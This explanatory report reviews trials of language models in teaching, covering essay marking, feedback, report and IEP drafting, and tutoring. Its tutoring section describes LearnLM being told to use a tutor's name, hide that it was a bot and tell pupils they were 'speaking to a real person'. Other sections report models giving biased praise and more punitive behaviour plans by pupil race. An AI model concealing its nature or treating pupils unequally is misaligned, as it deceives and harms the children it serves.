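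*Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) reports poorer results on 1,000 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10 (roughly ages 11 to 16), which human raters had scored from 1 to 6. The study tested 18 open-weight models, which a school could in principle run without sending pupils' work to an outside company. The best of them agreed with the human raters at a kappa of 0.60, compared with 0.745 between human raters. The newest commercial models did better. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.75, level with the human raters, but on only 50 essays, so the true figure could plausibly be between 0.59 and 0.85.

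The open-weight models all made the same kind of error, a milder version of Marker A's. They gave 97% of essays a 2, 3 or 4, while people gave those scores to 85%. On average, the models gave 4.0 to essays that people scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that people scored 1. Their scores are least reliable at these extremes, where a teacher would look for pupils who need urgent help or harder work.

The study also shows the limits of agreement as a measure. Human scores rose steeply with essay length. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to work out how to convert a word count into a score. Scores based on word count alone reached a kappa of 0.69, higher than any open-weight model marking unaided. Longer essays are often better, but no school would want a marker that only counted words. Combining length with the scores of three models raised kappa to 0.76.

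Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap in their results. The GCSE models had a mark scheme written for each question, while the American ones had a single general description of each score level. The GCSE examiners also agreed with each other less about English than the American raters did, so the models had a lower level of agreement to match. Results from one setting may also not hold in another. In a University of Cambridge project on undergraduate psychology essays, AI and human markers agreed on the degree band only 35% to 63% of the time, depending on the university.

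### Choosing the better of two scripts

In comparative judgement, a judge reads two scripts and picks the better one instead of marking each directly. After many decisions, by several judges or by one judge and a language model, a statistical model places every script on a single scale. People usually find it easier to say which of two essays is better than to decide whether one deserves 14 or 15 out of 20.

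The same seems to be true of language models. No More Marking, a British company that runs comparative judgement for schools, first asked models to give each script a mark. Its *Updates from our AI assessment projects* reports a correlation of only 0.5 between those marks and the same pupils' scores on another assessment, where 1 would be a perfect match. Human comparative judgement routinely reaches 0.7 or more.

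In March 2025 the company tested models as judges of writing by 5,251 Year 7 pupils (ages 11 to 12) from 44 schools. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could 'revolutionise' assessment* reported that the AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions. In the company's previous Year 7 assessment, human judges had agreed with each other 87% of the time. Each decision was a choice between two scripts, so guessing would produce 50% agreement, and these percentages are not comparable with exact agreement on a six-point scale. The AI judged each pair twice to remove a tendency to favour a script because of its position.

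A larger round followed in the autumn, with about 70,000 scripts from 177 schools. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that the AI agreed with 83% of 133,983 human decisions. Most disagreements were over scripts of similar quality, and only 324 involved a gap of more than 80 points on a scale from about 300 to 700. Agreement was lower, at 77%, for history essays, where judges must also assess subject knowledge.

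No More Marking recommends that AI make 90% of the decisions and teachers 10%, partly so that the teachers' decisions can serve as a check. In one school in the March trial, a head of department did all the human judging for 269 pupils in an hour and 12 minutes, a task that would otherwise occupy a whole department. But No More Marking sells the service, and its staff were the ones who reviewed the largest disagreements between the AI and human judges and concluded that the humans were at fault. Schools would have more reason for confidence if an independent evaluator had reached the same conclusion.

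Comparative judgement only places a pupil's writing on a scale. It can show that the writing is weaker than most, but the pupil still needs a person or a tool to explain how to improve it.

### More feedback in the same time

The best evidence on written comments comes from two randomised trials in the Stanford team's November 2026 review. Both took place in American universities, where teaching assistants (usually students themselves) do much of the marking.

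*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback software with 11 teaching assistants and 354 students on an economics course. For each marking criterion, the software found the relevant sentences in an essay, judged whether they met the criterion and suggested a comment, which the teaching assistant could use, edit or dismiss. Teaching assistants with suggestions gave an average of 10.5 comments per essay on the first assignment, compared with 6.6 without, and 15.1 on the second, compared with 7.5. Their comments were also more likely to tell students what to do next without giving away the answer.

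Students who received this feedback scored half a standard deviation higher on their second drafts, enough to move an average student to about the 70th percentile. They did no better on a later test of the same economics. The result for the drafts calls for some caution because the software that scored them used the same criteria and much the same method as the software that suggested the comments. A human expert who checked 60 essays agreed with about 85% of the scoring software's judgements.

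In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues studied a machine-learning course where giving feedback was optional. Eleven teaching assistants saw an AI draft of the feedback for a random half of the submissions, each time after marking the answer. They gave feedback 10.8 percentage points more often when they had a draft, and students found the comments about as useful as those written without one. The assistants said the drafts sometimes identified errors they had missed. In 3.9% of cases they would have lowered the mark after seeing the draft.

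Walker and colleagues say these studies show more and better feedback without extra time. That is accurate for the economics course, where marking took about as long with the software as without it. On the machine-learning course, however, the feedback stage took about 10.5 seconds longer per submission, which would add about 26 minutes over 150 answers.

The drafts therefore improved quality but saved no time. This makes sense, because a draft saves typing, but the marker still has to read the student's work and now has to read the draft too. When a marker would otherwise have written nothing, even a perfect draft adds time. The first results of a British trial in universities and colleges are similar. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking 'complex', trial finds* (2026) reports that keeping academics in charge of AI marking may save them no time in the long run.

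A school that wants to save time instead has to decide what its teachers will stop doing. They could give the same number of comments as before and finish earlier, or let the model's comments go straight to pupils. Some evidence suggests that sending comments straight to pupils need not harm their writing. In a trial with 391 German pupils in grades 10 and 11, which Walker and colleagues also cover, AI and teacher feedback produced no statistically significant difference in revisions or later writing. In a large Brazilian trial, adding human graders to AI feedback did not raise essay scores further. But no teacher would then be able to catch a bad comment before a pupil reads it.

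### Where the feedback goes wrong

Some errors are easy to miss because the feedback is correct but incomplete. Šekrst and Kovačić (2026), in *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind*, asked six models to correct and explain mistakes typical of university students learning English for biotechnology. Every model found at least 97% of the errors in 15 sentences with ordinary grammatical mistakes. In five grammatical sentences that used the wrong vocabulary for scientific writing, the models found between 11% and 79% of the problems.

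One of the five test sentences described a "fat-liking colored substance" in tomatoes that protects against "heart and blood vessel diseases". An instructor would want "lipophilic", "pigment" and "cardiovascular". GPT-4o made small changes of style but left these phrases alone, so a student would have had no reason to think anything was wrong. It found 4 of 18 such terms at first, and 17 when the researchers' instructions named the subject, the topic and the expected style. Five sentences are too few to rank the models, but the size of this improvement suggests that a teacher's knowledge of the course matters more than the choice of model.

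Adding information about the pupil can have the opposite effect. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders (ages 13 to 14). They submitted each essay several times, changing only a sentence about its author, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is White", and compared the words in the feedback.

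The models used words such as "great", "excellent" and "powerful" more often, and "evidence", "unclear" and "grammar" less often, when an essay was labelled as a Black pupil's than when the same essay was labelled as a white pupil's. They commented more on correct English when the essay was labelled as a Hispanic pupil's, and more warmly and personally when it was labelled as a girl's. The researchers say that pupils identified by race, language or disability received too much praise and too little substantive criticism. Mei Tan, the lead author, told The Hechinger Report that the models "are picking up on the biases that humans exhibit".

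In practice, teachers are most likely to supply labels about learning needs. When the prompt said that a pupil was learning English, the comments shifted towards spelling and verb tenses and away from argument and evidence. The essay and its errors were the same with and without the label, so the pupil lost advice about the argument because of the label, although a teacher might defend the shift as sensible adaptation.

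The study tested older models, the newest being GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and did not measure whether the feedback affected pupils' writing. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the researchers gave only a name associated with a particular group. The simplest precaution is therefore to leave out labels and describe what the writing needs. Checking each comment is unlikely to be enough, since "Your personal story is powerful!" is a good comment on its own. The bias shows up only across hundreds of essays, and a teacher approving one draft at a time does not see that comparison.

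Marks can be unequal too. In an earlier test that FutureEd describes, GPT-4o scored 13,121 essays almost a point lower than human markers did on average, and about 1.1 points lower for Asian American pupils. Those pupils also had higher human scores (4.3, compared with 3.7 overall), so part of the extra gap could come from the models' tendency to score strong work closer to the middle, though the pupils would lose marks whatever the cause.

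### What teachers learn from marking

Even if a model marks accurately, teachers who rely on it could miss what a class has misunderstood, because reading pupils' work is one of the main ways they find out. FutureEd gives the example of a teacher who sees run-on sentences in essay after essay and plans a lesson on how to break them up. A teacher who hadn't read the essays might not think to plan that lesson. Šekrst and Kovačić similarly argue that if AI removes errors before a language instructor sees the text, nothing prompts the instructor to explain them in class.

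A model can read all thirty essays and report that nineteen contain run-on sentences, with examples. It might do this better than a tired teacher, who remembers the last few scripts best and misses things, as the assistants on the machine-learning course did. But a summary contains what someone asked the model to look for. A teacher reading the scripts may also notice something nobody thought to ask about, such as a usually careful pupil who has stopped trying.

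The Stanford review includes the main trial of such summaries, by Lim and colleagues. The trial involved 874 American teachers using ASSISTments, an online platform that already gives teachers reports on pupils' assignments. Some could also call up an AI summary of common learning gaps, concepts to review and pupils who needed support. Over eight weeks, their pupils started and completed more assignments, but the quality of the work did not measurably improve. The summaries also made no significant difference to the teacher activity that the platform recorded, so it is unclear how they helped.

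This evidence modestly supports summaries but does little to test the objection, because neither group gave up reading pupils' work to take part. The objection rests mostly on classroom experience and on reasoning about how teachers plan. A direct test would have some teachers mark a set of work themselves and others receive only a summary, then ask both groups to predict what their pupils would get wrong next.

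Schools can also have teachers keep doing some of the reading. In No More Marking's *An AI marking case study*, Amaryllis Barton, an English teacher in Stratford-upon-Avon, made 26 comparisons for a class of 26, so she saw every script twice, and dictated a comment on each. This took her under 20 minutes, though she already knew the work from earlier drafts. The company estimates that conventional marking would have taken at least four hours. This arrangement depends on the class teacher doing the judging. If one head of department judges for a whole year group, the other teachers may read none of the work. Barton's pupils said that knowing a person had read their writing mattered more than they had expected, and that they could accept the AI's comments only if they knew she agreed with them.

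## Letters, school reports and special-needs paperwork

The case for handing teachers' work to a language model is strongest for paperwork. Teachers write letters home and school reports repeatedly, in set formats and outside lessons. Among teachers in England who have used AI for schoolwork, about four in ten have used it for letters, and a similar share have used it for reports. A letter about a museum trip is close to an ideal task because the same text goes to thirty families and the teacher can check the date, price and packed-lunch details in seconds. A model can write less of a document that depends more on knowing the pupil, such as a school report about one child or a legal plan setting out the help that a pupil with a disability will get.

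### One school report, from notes to text

Suppose a Year 4 teacher (ages eight to nine) has to write the maths paragraph of a report on a pupil called Leila. The teacher's notes read: "Tables secure. Column subtraction goes wrong with zeros, e.g. 402 − 178. Silent in group work in autumn, led her group on the bridge project in spring." The teacher gives a chatbot the notes without the name and asks for a warm paragraph for parents. The draft might contain these sentences:

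| Sentence in the draft | What the model supplied | What only the teacher knows |
|---|---|---|
| "She has had a very positive year in maths." | All of it | Whether it is true |
| "She recalls her times tables quickly and accurately." | "Quickly" | That she is accurate but slow |
| "She is developing her confidence with subtraction." | A lack of confidence in place of a particular error | That the trouble is zeros |
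| "It has been wonderful to see her lead her group on the bridge project." | "Wonderful" | That she hardly spoke in the autumn, which is why leading the group mattered |
| "Regular practice at home would help." | Standard advice | What to practise, and whether anyone at home has time |

The edited text sent home might read: "Leila knows her times tables. She goes wrong in subtraction when the top number has a zero in it, as in 402 − 178, and ten minutes a week on sums like that would help. She hardly spoke in group work in the autumn, but in the spring she led her group's bridge project."

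Little of the draft is left. It may still have been useful, because many people find it easier to revise a paragraph than to start one, and this teacher has 29 more to write. But if the teacher had entered only "good at tables, weak at subtraction", the model would have produced an equally smooth paragraph, and Leila's parents could not have told how little the teacher had noticed.

### Ten hours a week in Northern Ireland

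The two English planning trials provide little evidence about time saved on paperwork. Google's *How AI is giving Northern Ireland teachers time back* reports one of the largest savings for work that includes paperwork. In a six-month pilot, 100 teachers used Google's Gemini model and other Google tools, and reported saving an average of 10 hours a week. Google supplied the technology and worked with C2k, the Education Authority's technology programme for schools.

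The teachers estimated the ten hours themselves, and Google, whose product they were using, published the figure without mentioning a comparison group. It is hard to believe as a net saving, because ten hours is nearly all the time the average OECD teacher spends on lesson preparation and administration combined, and far more than the 49 minutes teachers saved on planning in the Aila trial.

Some of the gap may come from what teachers counted. They found more than 600 uses for Gemini, and one school's head of ICT also turned curriculum material into podcasts for exam revision. A teacher who would never have made a podcast without Gemini might count the hours it would have taken as time saved, although the working week is no shorter. The same head of ICT uses Gemini for letters to parents and risk assessments for class outings, but Google gives no separate figure for time saved on paperwork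 in the pilot. A teacher can spot a wrong date in a letter more easily than a hazard missing from a risk assessment, which they would notice only if they knew the route.

In May 2026 the government announced that it would spend £10.7 million on AI licences for all teaching staff in Northern Ireland (Department of Education, *Givan announces roll out of AI tools and training*, 2026). The education minister, Paul Givan, cited an independent review of teacher workload as a reason. Giving the licences first to schools chosen at random would have been a cheap way to find out how much time they save.

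### Legal plans for pupils with disabilities

In the United States, federal law requires an individualized education program (IEP) for pupils who need special education. The IEP records what the pupil can do now, sets measurable goals for the year and lists the services the school must provide. Mary Acebu, a special education teacher in California, told NPR (*Overworked and understaffed*, 2026) that writing three or four goals for one pupil used to take her about 45 minutes, partly because she had to search a thick binder for the state standards that fitted. She now uses chatbots she has set up with those standards, and checks everything as the last step.

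Casey Celeste, another special education teacher, says a solid IEP takes four to six hours without AI and less than half that with it, according to Edutopia's *Staying Human While Using AI for IEPs* (2026). *How AI Tools Halved This District's IEP Prep Time* (Peetz Stephens, 2026) reports a similar reduction across a school district. Celeste's figures are one enthusiast's estimate, but a large saving is more plausible for IEPs than for lesson planning, because each IEP is long and much of the work is putting notes into formal language.

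The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, surveyed 275 special education teachers in the summer of 2025. Blad (2025), in *Teachers Are Using AI to Help Write IEPs. Advocates Have Concerns*, reports that 57% had used AI in the previous school year for IEPs or for 504 plans, which set out adjustments for pupils with disabilities under a different law. The figure was 39% a year earlier. The share who had AI write a plan in full rose from 8% to 15%. CDT worries most about this use, though the 15% is only about 40 teachers in this sample, and they may have edited the result.

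#### Individual fit and standard wording

When a prompt leaves out details, a language model tends to follow the usual pattern for such documents. Asked for an alphabet goal, it might propose that the child name 20 of the 26 letters aloud. Many of Celeste's pupils do not speak, so that goal would be useless for them, even though it is measurable. She has to tell the model what the child can do, and then it can suggest other ways to find out which letters the child knows.

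The law requires an IEP to fit the particular pupil. CDT argues that if AI drafts a plan from a few details and a teacher barely edits it, the plan would probably fail that requirement, according to K-12 Dive. Ariana Aboulafia, who led CDT's report, told NPR that pattern-based models are to some extent "inherently incompatible with a process that legally requires individualization".

That goes too far, I think most special education teachers would reply, because plans were often generic before AI.

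Before chatbots, many teachers used software that offered drop-down menus of ready-made goals. Olivia Coleman of the University of Central Florida, who is reviewing 1,100 anonymised IEPs from that period, told Blad that she can often tell from repeated wording which plans came from the same teacher. A model given detailed notes may well do better than a menu, but its text looks individual even when it is not. A parent who can recognise a stock goal may miss one in a paragraph that also mentions the child's love of trains.

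Coleman and Danielle Waterfield of the University of Virginia had experienced teachers write goals from a pupil's profile and then use ChatGPT to draft goals from the same profile. Ratings of the two sets on six dimensions, including clarity and measurability, showed no statistically significant difference. This is encouraging, but it does not prove that the two sets were equally good. The teachers were also given a finished profile, and in practice finding out what belongs in the profile is a large part of the work. Less experienced teachers may gain more. In a 2024 study from the University of North Carolina, reviewers preferred the goals of teachers who had received advice on using ChatGPT to those of teachers who had not.

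#### Courts and official guidance

American courts do not seem to have ruled on an AI-written plan yet. In NASET's *Special Educator e-Journal* (2026), the legal scholar Perry Zirkel describes what he calls the initial appearance of AI in special education litigation. In that case, a federal court in Utah ordered the lawyer for a pupil's parents to pay the school district $7,000 for citing cases that AI had invented.

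In October 2025 a federal appeals court revived a family's claim against the Salt Lake City school district in a case that did not involve AI. According to KSL's *Federal court victory for teen with Down syndrome sparks hope*, the district had tried to place a boy with Down syndrome in a separate class for pupils with severe disabilities without assessing him individually. Parents could make a similar complaint if a model based a child's plan on the diagnosis rather than on the child's own needs.

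State guidance conflicts. Georgia told educators in January 2025 not to use AI for "high stakes" purposes such as IEPs, partly because parents may see the result as detached from their child's needs. *Ohio's AI in Education Strategy*, last updated by the state's Department of Education and Workforce in December 2025, lists first drafts, annual goals and summaries of colleagues' statements as possible uses. Under the strategy, schools should tell families when they use AI, and the team responsible for the plan makes the final decisions. Ohio's list is closer to what teachers already do, but the strategy cites web articles, not trials, for the benefits.

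Parents may be less opposed to the use of AI in special-needs plans than Georgia assumes. In CDT's survey, 64% of the 336 parents of a child with an IEP or 504 plan thought it was a good idea for teachers to use AI to develop or inform these plans. The question did not cover plans written entirely by AI.

#### England's plans

In England the equivalent document is the education, health and care plan (EHC plan). The local council writes it using advice from the school, psychologists and others, so AI drafting mainly saves council staff time. But some teachers told Wespieser that they use AI to draft targets for these plans.

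Councils have a strong reason to want faster drafts of education, health and care plans (EHCPs). *Choosing AI for EHCP work?*, by Imosphere, a company that sells drafting software, quotes official figures of 718,800 plans in force, with fewer than half of new ones issued within the legal limit of 20 weeks. Stoke-on-Trent's council has used AI to extract information from documents such as psychologists' reports and write it into a plan, according to Local Government Lawyer. Somerset Council's *Improving Education, Health and Care Plan processes* says the council's drafting tool will never determine how much provision a child receives. Children and Families Newcastle's *The Role of AI in the EHCP Process* says the case worker is responsible for everything in the plan.

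There is little evidence of results. Agilisys (2026), another supplier, says council teams used its tool 6,939 times between September 2025 and July 2026, under the heading "Almost 7,000 children supported". A count of uses does not show that any plan was written faster or was better. Detail could also be lost twice if a school uses one model to write its advice and the council uses another to summarise it.

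### The same behaviour, different names

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that assesses technology for children, examined four AI assistants for teachers in August 2025: Gemini in Google Classroom, Khanmigo's Teacher Assistant, Curipod and MagicSchool. It rated them "Moderate Risk" overall and found that they could save time on routine tasks and help teachers adapt good existing materials (Common Sense Media, 2025).

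Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* gives stricter advice on documents about individual pupils. It tells teachers to avoid using AI to generate IEPs, 504 plans, behaviour plans or progress reports, because these draw on many sources over a long period and the tools work from limited information. That would rule out a good deal of what teachers now do, including a version of Leila's report. But the reason applies much less when a teacher supplies full notes and uses the model for the wording than when a teacher types in two lines and accepts the result.

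The assessment also tested behaviour plans. The researchers gave Gemini and MagicSchool the same description of a pupil who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran it 50 times with names typical of white Americans and 50 times with names typical of Black Americans, half male and half female. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) gives three examples from Gemini. The plan for Annie recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" and positive reinforcement, while the plan for Lakeesha recommended "immediate" responses to aggression. The plan for Kareem recommended only defining expectations clearly and teaching replacement behaviours.

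A model's answer varies from one run to the next, so three plans prove little by themselves. The evidence comes from the whole set, in which plans for pupils with Black-associated names were more punitive. In *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says the individual plans for those pupils looked "pretty good" until he compared the two groups. A teacher who generates only one plan has nothing to compare it with. Tan and colleagues found the same problem with feedback on essays.

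Google and MagicSchool both told Chalkbeat that they could not replicate the findings. Google still turned off the Classroom shortcut that prompted teachers to generate behaviour strategies while it did more testing. MagicSchool said that it already warns users about bias and tells them not to enter pupils' names. Both products may have changed since, so only a new test could show whether the difference remains. In the meantime, teachers lose nothing by leaving out a child's name, since it doesn't help in working out how to calm the child down.

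### Pupil data in prompts

Leaving out a pupil's name also helps with privacy, but not enough. CDT warns that the company running a chatbot can collect whatever a teacher types into it and will probably store it. In the United States, sharing pupils' information this way may break the federal law on pupils' records, depending on the version of the chatbot and whether the school has an agreement with the company. Among teachers in England who have never used AI for schoolwork, 24% give data protection as a reason.

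Other details can identify a pupil as surely as a name. TCEA, an American association for educational technology, advises teachers to remove ID numbers, birthdates and any combination of details specific enough to point to one child. It also says that anonymised prompts give the model everything it needs for a strong IEP draft. That is doubtful for pupils with the most unusual needs, because the details that make a plan individual are often the ones that identify the pupil. Celeste's drafts fit the child because she tells ChatGPT "every single thing I know about this child without using their name". But in a small school, a rare condition, an age and a favourite hobby may be enough for anyone local to work out who the pupil is.

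A school can ease this conflict by choosing a tool under a contract that limits what data the company may keep and how it may use them. Northern Ireland is providing its licences through a managed service partly because many teachers were already using public tools. Even under such a contract, a data breach could still expose the records, as Aboulafia told NPR, but the contract lets a teacher give the model enough information without breaking the rules, which a free personal account may not.

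### Removing the paperwork instead

Northern Ireland's education department says its AI licences will help to "cut unnecessary administrative tasks". If a task is unnecessary, a school or ministry can stop asking for it. Suppose a teacher writes two reports a year on each of 30 pupils, at 15 minutes a report, which takes 15 hours in total. A model that halves the time saves seven and a half hours, and the teacher spends the rest prompting and checking. Dropping one of the two reports saves just as much time, without sending pupil data outside the school or creating drafts to check. Parents would lose a report, so the school should first ask whether they found the second one useful. Faster drafting makes it less likely that anyone will ask, and may even lead schools to demand more reports.

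Other work is necessary but does not need a teacher. Elizabeth Bettini of Boston University, who studies the working conditions of special education teachers, told Blad that they work about 10 hours a week outside the school day, largely on paperwork and managing cases. She recommends setting aside time for this work during the school day and having office staff schedule meetings, contact parents and make copies. Paul Stone, a colleague of Acebu's who has started using her chatbot, told NPR he would like the job split in two, "one paperwork job and one working with the kids". These remedies cost money every year, which may be why administrators find a software licence more attractive.

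Schools have much less freedom with plans that the law requires. They cannot abolish these plans, and parents have reasons to defend them, because a written plan lets parents hold a school or council to its promises. In England, the government expects to introduce a bill on special educational needs in early 2027, and Tirraoro (2026), in *Early 2027 for Education and SEND Bill*, links parents' trust in the bill to what happens to their rights.

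## Help for teachers during lessons

A language model can also augment a teacher's work by helping them respond better to pupils, even if it saves no time. However, few teachers in England have used AI to deliver a lesson.

The interaction between a teacher and pupils in a lesson, often called classroom dynamics, includes attention, questions, behaviour, discussion and relationships. A teacher who asks a class whether 0.45 is larger than 0.5 hears one answer, but also notices who is copying a neighbour and who has stopped listening, and may remember that the boy at the back hates being wrong in public. A text-based system has only typed or transcribed words, so it can detect a wrong answer and the teacher's reply, but not a puzzled face. Much of the research has therefore looked at tutoring by online chat, where most of the interaction is already text.

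### Suggestions at the moment of a mistake

Tutor CoPilot is a tool for human tutors who teach maths by chat. Suppose a pupil types that 0.45 is larger than 0.5 "because 45 is bigger than 5". Tutors at FEV Tutor, the American company that used the tool, often answered mistakes with scripted lines such as "Please try again", or gave away the answer. With Tutor CoPilot, the tutor can press a button instead:

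1. The software collects the lesson topic and the last ten chat messages, and replaces the names with placeholders.
2. It sends them to OpenAI's GPT-4 with instructions based on expert reasoning. To write these, the researchers had asked experienced teachers to think aloud about how they would respond to pupils' mistakes.
3. The model drafts three replies that use different strategies. One might ask how many tenths each number has, another might set an easier comparison, and a third might work through a similar example.
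4. The tutor sends one of them, edits it, asks for another or chooses from seven more strategies. The pupil sees only what the tutor sends.

Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested Tutor CoPilot from late March to mid-May 2024 in nine schools in the southern United States. They randomly assigned tutors to have the tool or not, and 783 of those tutors later taught 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6 (roughly ages 8 to 12). Sessions usually ended with a short test, which pupils had to pass without help before moving to the next topic. Pupils passed in 66% of sessions when their tutor had Tutor CoPilot and in 62% when the tutor did not.

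The gain was larger for tutors whom the company had rated lowest before the trial, but the difference could be due to chance. Their pupils' pass rate was 65% with the tool and 56% without it. The lowest-rated tutors gained about 6 points more than the highest-rated ones, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. A larger gain for weaker tutors would make sense, because they have more to learn from an expert's suggestion.

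Tutors used the tool in only 29% of the sessions in which they had it. If those sessions produced the whole 4-point gain, using the tool raised the pass rate in them by about 14 points. But tutors who had the tool also received extra training, with examples of real mistakes and expert replies, and this may have improved their teaching even when they didn't use it. Wang and colleagues think any such effect was small, because all the tutors had already had similar training.

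The tutors' messages changed only a little. Tutors with the tool were about 10% more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking, but such requests made up about 3% of messages, so the increase was roughly three per thousand messages. They also gave less generic praise. The software that classified the messages could not reliably recognise hints or explanations of a concept, so it may have missed some of the improvement.

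The trial found no effect on end-of-year maths scores. Pupils moved between tutors from session to session, so most had little contact with the tool. The researchers estimate that a full year of tutoring with it would raise scores by 0.024 standard deviations, and that confirming such a small effect would take about 16,000 pupils.

The GPT-4 fees for the tool come to an estimated $20 per tutor per year, based on $1,420 for 429 tutors over two months. This estimate leaves out the cost of building the software and training the tutors, and it would rise if tutors used the tool more. The researchers contrast it with a coaching programme that costs at least $4,800 per teacher per year, but that figure includes much more than software fees.

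### When the model writes and the tutor approves

Since 2024, researchers have also tested a larger role for the model than in Tutor CoPilot, where tutors write their own messages and ask for help when they want it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, an online maths platform. In some sessions, LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini adapted for teaching, drafted every message, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one before the pupil saw it.

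The trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. When pupils got the first question on a topic wrong, some received a written hint, and others chatted with either a human tutor or LearnLM supervised by a tutor. The researchers randomly assigned pupils to hints or tutoring, then randomly chose the type of tutoring for each session. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers.

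| Pupils who then... | Written hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake at the next attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question on the topic right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of tutoring were clearly better than hints at helping pupils correct a mistake. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over tutors alone on the next topic is much less certain, since the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The trial suggests that supervised AI tutoring was about as good as a qualified teacher working alone. This result doesn't justify Eedi's stronger announcement that AI tutoring with human supervision "outperforms human-only support".

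Tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. The share rises to 76.4% if it includes drafts with only one or two characters changed, usually to remove an emoji. The most common reason for an edit was pace, as LearnLM kept asking pupils to explain answers they had already got right. One tutor described pupils' typical reaction as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" About a fifth of edits changed the tone.

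The researchers also report only five factual errors and no harmful content. But the review that found the errors seems to have covered only the 926 drafts that tutors changed, so it would have missed any mistake a tutor approved without noticing.

#### What a high approval rate implies

The approval rate supports the case for augmentation. Tutors stayed in charge, had less to write and could concentrate on the messages that needed their judgement. When asked for LearnLM's most useful feature, 82% of them chose the ability to support several pupils at once. But an employer who wants fewer tutors could also cite the approval rate, and argue that it is expensive to pay qualified teachers to approve messages that usually need no change.

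The approval rate alone can't settle this disagreement. A session had about eight messages, so tutors changed about two per session on average, and one badly judged message may be enough to make a pupil give up. The trial also had no group in which LearnLM worked unsupervised, so it can't show how much the tutors' edits helped.

After the trial, the researchers ran a small simulation in which six tutors taught and six others played pupils. With LearnLM, tutors handled an average of 3.5 chats at once instead of 2.3, but each chat took longer. The researchers estimate that sessions per hour rose from about 35 to 41. At that rate, six tutors could do the work of seven. A school could use the extra capacity to help more pupils or employ fewer tutors.

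Removing the tutor would also change what pupils are told about the tool. LearnLM's instructions gave it a tutor's name and told it not to reveal that it was a bot. One suggested reply to rude pupils reminded them that they were "speaking to a real person". Pupils had learned beforehand that their tutors might use AI, and a real person approved every message, but the reply would be false without that person.

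Eedi's *Launched* describes a second, larger trial with Google DeepMind, covering 1,525 pupils in ten UK schools over 12 weeks. The trial measures learning with another company's assessment instead of relying on Eedi's own questions.

### Gemini in a whole class

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and the education technology organisation Fab AI, reports a trial of a language model in ordinary maths lessons in Sierra Leone. The trial ran from October to December 2025 and covered 1,763 pupils in 48 classes at 12 schools. Half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning, a mode that mostly responds with questions instead of answers, in two of their four weekly lessons. The other half had their usual lessons.

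Teachers had plenty to do when pupils used Gemini. In training, they learned to set the lesson's objectives in advance, write the first prompts for pupils to type and prepare sentence openings for the board. During the lesson, they introduced the topic and put pupils in pairs, with one typing and the other taking notes. Several said they paired stronger pupils with weaker ones. Teachers then walked round, checked that pairs were on task and helped pupils who could not phrase a question. Afterwards, they led a class discussion and summed up.

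This made some lessons harder to run. Two teachers in the focus groups felt overloaded with questions. One said that many pupils had trouble reading and were "calling from all angles" for help, whereas in a normal lesson everybody would be listening to the teacher. Gemini also did not reliably save time on preparation. One teacher said preparing took less time, and another said it took more because there were so many options to choose from.

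At the end, pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 SD higher than those in the other classes, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The estimate uses the 1,423 pupils who took the test both before and after, and the true effect could plausibly be between 0.03 and 0.49 SD. The effect was about 0.35 SD in grade 8 but slightly negative in grade 7, which had only 16 of the 48 classes. Pupils who were already better at maths gained more.

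The comparison classes had neither the devices nor the new lesson format, so the trial measures the effect of the whole package, not of Gemini alone. The researchers describe the teachers' contribution as essential.

Google, which makes Gemini, had a large part in the trial. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, led the research collaboration, and Google.org and the Gates Foundation helped to pay for it. As safeguards, the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, and an outside consultancy, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

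These safeguards make biased scores unlikely, but they do not cover how Google presents the result. The report equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. That figure is so large for a nine-week trial because it is based on how little pupils in low- and middle-income countries typically learn in a year, about 0.15 to 0.2 SD on the figures used.

### Feedback on recorded lessons

Software can also help after a lesson by transcribing a recording and showing the teacher how the discussion went. Dorottya Demszky of Stanford University has studied tools that detect "uptake", which means building on what a pupil has just said. For example, if a pupil adds fractions by adding the tops together and the bottoms together, the teacher can build on that by asking what the method gives for a half plus a half, instead of replying "Not quite, anyone else?" The pupil can then see that the answer,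 two quarters, must be wrong.

*Can Automated Feedback Improve Teachers' Uptake of Student Ideas?* (Demszky, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of feedback with 1,136 instructors on an online programming course. The tool, M-Powering Teachers, gave each instructor a private page. According to NCTQ, an American organisation that studies teacher quality, the page showed how often the instructor had built on students' remarks, gave examples from the transcript and included questions to help the instructor set a goal for the next lesson.

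The feedback increased uptake by 13%, and Demszky and colleagues found weaker evidence that students were more satisfied and completed more assignments. Instructors did not always look at the feedback, but FutureEd notes that they were more likely to when they received more frequent email reminders. Demszky and Liu also found that uptake improved in a later trial with 414 mentors who taught high-school pupils one to one online (*M-powering teachers*).

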